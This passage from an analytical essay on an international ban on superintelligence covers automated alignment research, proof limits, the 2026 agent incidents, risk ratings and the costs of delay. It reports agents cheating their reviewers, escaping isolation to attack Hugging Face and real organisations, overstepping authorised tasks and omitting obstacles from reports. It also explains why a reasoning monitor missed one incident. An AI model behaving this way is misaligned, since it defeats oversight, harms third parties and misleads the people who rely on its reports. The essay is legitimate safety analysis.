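The percentages are not forecasts, because the models were acting out roles on instruction and another AI model judged whether the AI in the war game had escaped. The figures also assume that the fitted lines stay straight for models stronger than any in the study. The study does show that the outcome depends heavily on the task, so success at supervising a stronger debater would be poor evidence of success at supervising a stronger programmer.

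### Automated alignment research

If human researchers can't keep up with AI, perhaps AI can do the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is the best evidence for this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass safeguards. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, try it on a small open model for half an hour, and share the result with the others.

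The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea every time. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150.

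The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could test and improve their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. The methods also made all ten treated models somewhat worse at following detailed instructions, though not by enough to fail the study's check.

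Another experiment comes closer to meeting the standard. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the finished product after all of Anthropic's own training. But the two models were much closer in ability than people and a superintelligence would be.

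A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

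The approach also works only for failures that somebody can already measure. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude studied how a weak model can train a stronger one. They recovered 97 percent of the performance that weak supervision normally loses, compared with 23 percent for human researchers (Jengar (2026), *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*). Those agents also had a score they could use to track their progress, but nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence would turn on people once it could.

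### What mathematics can prove

A proof would not depend on tests that a model might recognise, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no general procedure can provide one. The argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

Imagine that someone had a perfect safety checker, which could read any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people. Then:

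1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if that ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes.
4. So the checker's verdict on the new program would also reveal whether *T* finishes.

Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a perfect safety checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues add that, for similar reasons, no general procedure can determine whether a program is superintelligent.

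The argument is valid, but a ban's administrators need only a proof about the system in front of them, not a checker that works on every program, and they can reject any system that comes without a proof. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will finish, yet anyone can see that a program that counts to ten and stops will. Engineers can restrict themselves to designs simple enough to prove things about. People already certify lifts, even though the same theorem rules out a universal safety checker for lift software.

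A related reply is that real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check every state a machine can be in. This is true, but there are far too many states to check in practice. The argument also still partly applies to a superintelligence that can write and run its own programs, because a proof about such a system would have to cover any program it might write, unless its design limits which programs it can run.

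Proofs about neural networks are still limited to small networks or narrow properties. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of 300-neuron networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, such as which advice a network would give when another plane was far away. Newer tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that a tiny change to a particular picture won't change its label. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved a minimum accuracy for very small relatives of today's language models whose only job was to pick the largest of a few numbers.

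AI may soon make proofs much easier to write. In November 2026 Mowshowitz mentioned a claimed computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though he had not yet examined the proof. But writing proofs faster would not provide the mathematical definition of harm that a proof about a superintelligence would need.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills. That August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation was scored. Besides getting around their isolation, the agents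 cooperated without being told to, which testing one agent at a time would not have revealed.

Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The exercises should have had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up left it on. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was a simulation. It changed its mind after a fuller investigation, and now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

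Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. Researchers replayed its run from various points and varied the evidence that the systems were real. Stronger evidence made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another Claude model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real, but this may have been luck, because it carried on in most replays. Anthropic calls the two underlying faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they had done.

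Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them had combined an exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real. One type of monitor that reads reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen would have caught it.

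On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems. In November, California sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The figure of 80 is an allegation and depends on what the state counts as an incident.

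Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

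### "Very low" risk

Throughout this period, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its models as very low. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 gave that rating in June, though it put the risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 24 July, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 repeated the rating for Anthropic's leading public model, Claude Fable 5, and said that Opus 5 had no new concerning properties. Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents six days later.

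The incidents don't necessarily contradict the ratings. Anthropic is estimating the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, and a model can break into a company's database without coming close to causing one. For a ban, it matters more how Anthropic arrives at "very low" and whether the same reasoning could ever apply to a superintelligence.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the model is unlikely to have dangerous goals, given experience with earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them. It adds that tests found no such goals, and that the model could not have undermined those tests, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. A superintelligence would be reliable at such tasks, so we could no longer rule out that it had undermined the tests, and their results would prove little. For the same reason, each gain in ability weakens the case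 for calling the next model safe, even if its test scores stay the same.

Anthropic's wording already reflects some of this. The company rated the risk from Opus 4.8 as very low, "but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", a model from spring 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects to treating the absence of a disaster as a sign that the risk is falling. He thinks the risk keeps rising by default until something happens.

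### Is control failing, or are people fixing the faults?

Someone who thinks control is failing can point out that agents from two leading companies broke into real organisations within a few months, and that Anthropic's audits missed the danger. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, and OpenAI's reveal less in their reasoning. If developers can't keep today's models inside an exercise, it is hard to see how they would contain much more capable ones.

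An optimist can reply that this is how engineers make a technology safe. The faults came to light while the damage was limited, and the companies published them. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 situation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. Isolation would have prevented the incidents, and the companies have since tightened it. Outside scrutiny is also increasing. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI has given four outside evaluators access to its models and systems.

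Both accounts fit the facts. The falling rates are good evidence that developers can reduce a failure once they have noticed it. It is much less certain that they notice enough failures, and their record is poor, since both companies learned of their worst failures from events rather than tests. Even the improved figure of 30 percent is high for a known fault. Anthropic is also cautious about that figure, because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

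The optimistic account also depends on having time to find and repair faults. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, and the company discovered it in August. The seven-month delay was tolerable because the model could do only limited damage. Developers could not count on the same chance to repair a superintelligence, which might use those months to make sure nobody could correct it.

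## How long a ban could hold and what it would cost

A ban that limited only large training runs might fail within a few years, while one that also restricted research and chip production could perhaps last for decades. Whether that would be long enough depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Scher and colleagues want governments to be ready for a halt lasting decades, though they think five years might reduce the risk substantially. During each extra year of a ban, more people would die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured.

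### What shortens a ban's life, and what lengthens it

Better training methods are the steadiest threat to a ban, because they reduce the number of chips a cheat has to hide. Suppose that training a superintelligence with today's methods would take 10^28 FLOP (nobody knows the real figure). Sixteen H100s at half speed perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so methods would have to become 40,000 times as efficient for them to finish the training in that time. With 10,000 hidden chips, a 63-fold improvement would be enough. The table starts from Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold gain each year.

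| Speed of algorithmic progress | Years until 10,000 hidden chips are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 2 | 5 |
| A quarter as fast | 7 | 18 |
| A tenth as fast | 18 | 46 |

If the true figure were ten times higher, the ban would gain only one year in the top row, but ten in the bottom row. How long a ban could hold therefore depends heavily on how much it slows research. If making such research a crime cut the effort by much less than Scher's guess of at least nine-tenths, the ban might last years instead of decades.

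The table also doesn't account for hidden chips wearing out. If a fifth of them failed each year and progress ran at a tenth of its present speed, methods would improve by 26 percent a year while the number of working chips fell by 20 percent. These effects would almost cancel, so a hidden stock would stay about as dangerous as it was at the start. But a careful cheat could store spares, and gaming computers would probably keep getting faster.

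Leaked methods and stolen models also help anyone cheating on the ban, because they accumulate while chips wear out. Closing the chip factories would do the most to make a ban last longer, since rebuilding the supply chain could take a decade or more, but MIRI's agreement lets monitored factories keep operating.

Skills fade as well. In the 2000s the United States struggled to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left. AI researchers who moved into other work would also forget much of what they never wrote down. The effect would probably be weaker for AI, because a new generation of researchers could learn a lot about how to train models from existing models.

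Political will may run out before any of this matters, because a ban that works prevents the disaster that would have shown it was necessary. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and refuse another one later, when it would help more. A 20-year ban would also have to last through five American presidential terms. If each term brought a 10 percent chance that the United States would withdraw, the overall chance of withdrawal would be 41 percent.

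### Would a ban store up a sudden jump?

When a ban ends, developers could combine the chips and ideas that had piled up during it, a reserve researchers call an overhang. Bostrom fears that an overhang would make AI advance more explosively than if development had never stopped, and that people would have no chance to get used to weaker systems first.

The size of the jump depends on what the ban restricts. Suppose it stops only large training runs for five years. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year and methods improved threefold a year, a rate near the bottom of the estimates, the largest possible training run would grow about 24,000-fold. If states instead froze the stock of chips and slowed research to a tenth of that pace, the largest possible run would less than double.

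The figure of 24,000 is too high for a real ban, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models with them, and methods would improve more slowly without large runs to test them on. The extra computing power would have arrived without a ban too, but it would have come into use over five years. The danger is that developers would use it all within a few months once the ban ended.

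Limiting chip production is therefore the most direct answer to the objection, but it would make today's AI services scarcer and more expensive. The alternative is to let chips accumulate but control how quickly developers may use them.

### Leaving in stages

In a staged exit, inspectors would stay in the data centres after the ban ended, and the limit on training would rise gradually. One cycle might go like this:

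1. The treaty's council permits a single monitored project to train a model slightly above the current limit, on isolated machines.
2. Independent examiners study the model and try to refute the developers' safety case.
3. If they fail, the council raises the limit for everyone else and permits the project to take another step.
4. If they succeed, the limit stays where it is, or falls.

If each step tripled the limit and took a year, going from 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP would take nine years, however many chips had accumulated. The council would also have to account for more efficient training methods. If training had become a hundred times as efficient during the ban, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match what 10^24 FLOP could do when the ban began, so the first step would have to start from 10^22 FLOP.

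A staged exit works only if governments decide together to end the ban. If the agreement collapses because a major power withdraws, nobody will wait a year between steps. The overhang is most dangerous in that case, so limits on chip production would still be useful as a precaution.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions in MIRI's agreement once there is a strong field of alignment research with years of successes, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. Some supporters of a slower, managed development of AI complain that the agreement has no exit plan. That overlooks these conditions, but Scher and colleagues do leave the details open, and their staged plan covers how to build up to the agreement, not how to leave it. They can reasonably answer that future officials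 will know more about what safe AI requires than anyone does now.

A stronger complaint is that the agreement might prevent the research needed to end it. Critics would let developers build the most capable systems that people can still reliably control, and use them to speed up safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that systems weak enough to be safe may not solve the hard problems, and that systems strong enough to solve them may not be safe. According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest instead creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition. That would take decades even if every step worked, because they would have to grow up first.

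### What a year's delay costs

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would end these deaths at once, a year's delay would mean that 0.7 percent of the people now living die who would otherwise have survived. The delay would therefore be worthwhile for people now living only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

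Whether a year of delay can reduce the risk that much depends on how fast safety research progresses. If the risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of delay removes 1 percentage point, the fourth 0.73 and the fifth 0.66. Someone who counts only people now living should therefore want to wait four years. At that starting risk, a delay of more than about 15 years could not be worth it to them, even if it eliminated the risk, because over a tenth of the people now living would have died by then. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a ban lasting decades but puts the risk at only 10 percent.

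Counting future generations changes the answer, because extinction would prevent all of them from living and a delay would not. The table shows how much the answer changes, again for a risk that starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Who and what counts | Risk reduction that a year's delay must buy | Longest delay worth having |
|---|---|---|
| People now living, if all such deaths would end | 0.7 percentage points | 4 years |
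| People now living, if cures would add only 20 years to each life | 0.23 points | 14 years |
| People now living and ten times as many in the future | 0.06 points | 27 years |
| People now living and a thousand times as many in the future | 0.0007 points | 69 years |

The 69-year figure leaves out dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a safe superintelligence might prevent. If these dangers carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, the figure would fall to 22 years.

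The second row assumes a smaller benefit. Someone who dies during the delay then loses 20 years, while the average victim of extinction loses about 60, counting the 40 they could expect anyway. Doubt about whether cures will come at all matters less than one might expect, because it also reduces the value of the lives that extinction would end. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If there is only a one-in-four chance of this, a year's delay must still lower the risk of extinction by 0.64 points.

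### Bostrom's calculation and its critics

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt at this kind of calculation, and it is surprising from someone known for his warnings about extinction. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it, so launching it immediately increases their life expectancy as long as the chance *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

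(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below 97 percent. That choice is between now and never. When waiting is also possible, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, *p* the initial risk and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The best time to launch is after

ln(*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)) / *r* years,

or immediately if the result is negative. With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for *m*₀ and 1/1,400 for *m*₁, the formula gives these delays.

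| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 10% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 26 years |
| 10% | None | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay is worthwhile only if the risk is high and safety research is slow, but still fast enough for the extra time to make a real difference. If the research is very fast, it will soon be finished and a long delay is unnecessary.

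These delays are too short, even on Bostrom's own assumption that only existing people count. At a death rate of 1 in 40, about 200 million people would die in the first year, over three times the real number. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but it is too high for the early years because most people alive today are still far from old age. With the real death rate, someone facing a 10 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year would wait about four years, as in the earlier calculation, rather than launch at once, as they would under Bostrom's formula.

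In extensions of the model, Bostrom finds that caring less about the distant future generally favours a longer wait, unless life after launch would also be much better than life now. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch. He also expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after human-level AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore recommends reaching human-level AI quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few years.

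Scher and colleagues would object that nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a pause planned for the last moment could come too late. Many more chips would also be in circulation by then.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the values behind the calculation. He writes that it ignores future generations, and that most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built a superintelligence. His claim about what people would accept is a guess, but the objection is strong. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Killing 97 percent of humanity for certain would then be about as good as leaving everyone alone, provided the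 survivors lived for 1,400 years, a trade hardly anyone would accept.

Bostrom anticipates part of this. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said that an overall judgement would also depend on other important factors. The paper doesn't endorse a particular policy. It also describes a case in which a long ban could be justified. If people became confident that other medical advances would soon slow ageing by 90 percent, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today would still be alive at the end. MIRI's agreement permits specialised medical AI, so medical progress during a ban might help to make a long wait acceptable.

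### Lost investment and new powers

MIRI prices 16 H100s at $500,000, or about $31,000 each. At that price, the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford counted in early 2026 would cost about $530 billion. The chips would keep some of this value under a ban because they could still run existing models. But investors have also paid in the expectation of much more capable models, and that part of their investment could suddenly become worthless. Bostrom worries that a recession would make people fight harder over what was left. The United States would also give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and would gain only safety in return.

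The powers that governments gain may do the more lasting harm. To enforce a ban, officials would read research plans, reward informants, and keep registers of computers and of the people who know how to build AI. An authoritarian government could use these powers against its opponents, for example by searching a newspaper's offices for hidden chips or barring a dissident scientist from travelling on the grounds that her skills are dangerous. On a council led by the United States and China, each country would probably block attempts to censure it for such abuses. Existing AI would also remain legal, including systems that recognise faces or read private messages.

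Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries as safeguards against abuse. These would help most in countries with independent courts. A treaty could also bar the use of inspection evidence in unrelated prosecutions and make domestic powers expire unless parliaments renew them. Expiry dates protect against abuse, but each one also gives opponents of the ban a chance to end it.

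A badly designed ban could concentrate power in another way. Bostrom warns that if it exempted national security, AI development would move from companies to armies, where the public would see less of it and the people in charge might use the technology to seize power.

### Slowing down instead

A slowdown would avoid some of these costs, and many people inside the industry now want one. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress, according to Fortune (2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted preparations for a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to the government because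 no laboratory can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, calling for a slower pace of improvement. He said that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wants outside evaluators in every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian states. Meanwhile, he would keep advanced chips away from China. He does not want to stop development, because he thinks stopping would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

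Miotti replied that slowing down "would do nothing" to reduce the danger of extinction, which is too strong. Suppose superintelligence is three years away at the present pace and six years away at half that pace. If alignment takes five years, the slowdown would prevent disaster, but if it takes twenty, the slowdown would only postpone disaster by three years. A slowdown therefore prevents disaster only if alignment is fairly easy, whereas a conditional ban, if it held, would last until alignment was solved.

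The first concrete offer came in November, when Anthropic said that for 14 days after training each new leading model, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Over six generations of models, these waiting periods would add up to only twelve weeks. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks 85 would be a fairer figure (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Anthropic calls the measure an experiment and a first small step, and it may be useful as practice for a longer delay.

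Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a position between Amodei's and Miotti's in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown or an agreement like MIRI's. If China's government seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. This plan has the advantage of covering what to do if the talks fail.

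A slowdown that included China would need much of the same enforcement system as a ban, since inspectors would still have to count chips and check training runs. It might be harder to police, because they would have to measure how fast development was going instead of whether it was happening. It also isn't clearly easier to agree on. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back.

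### A ban without an end

A permanent ban, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would need no safety test or exit plan. Companies would have less reason to keep chips and teams ready for its end, so AI capabilities would jump less if it did end. But the ban would give up the benefits of a safe superintelligence forever, which makes sense only if the risk will never fall far enough or if people don't want such a system at any level of safety. Governments would also have to enforce it forever. A ban with a 1 percent chance of failing each year would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. If it failed, the world might face superintelligence with little safety research, since a permanent ban gives scientists less reason to prepare.

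A conditional ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reconsider by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits, which the commission accepted in 1994, but members never agreed on the rest of the rules, and the suspension is still in force. Many people are glad of that, because they had come to oppose whaling regardless of how many whales there were. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same, though whales survived these exceptions. If members refused to lift a ban on superintelligence even after scientists had met its conditions, those who wanted it lifted would have a similar reason to leave.
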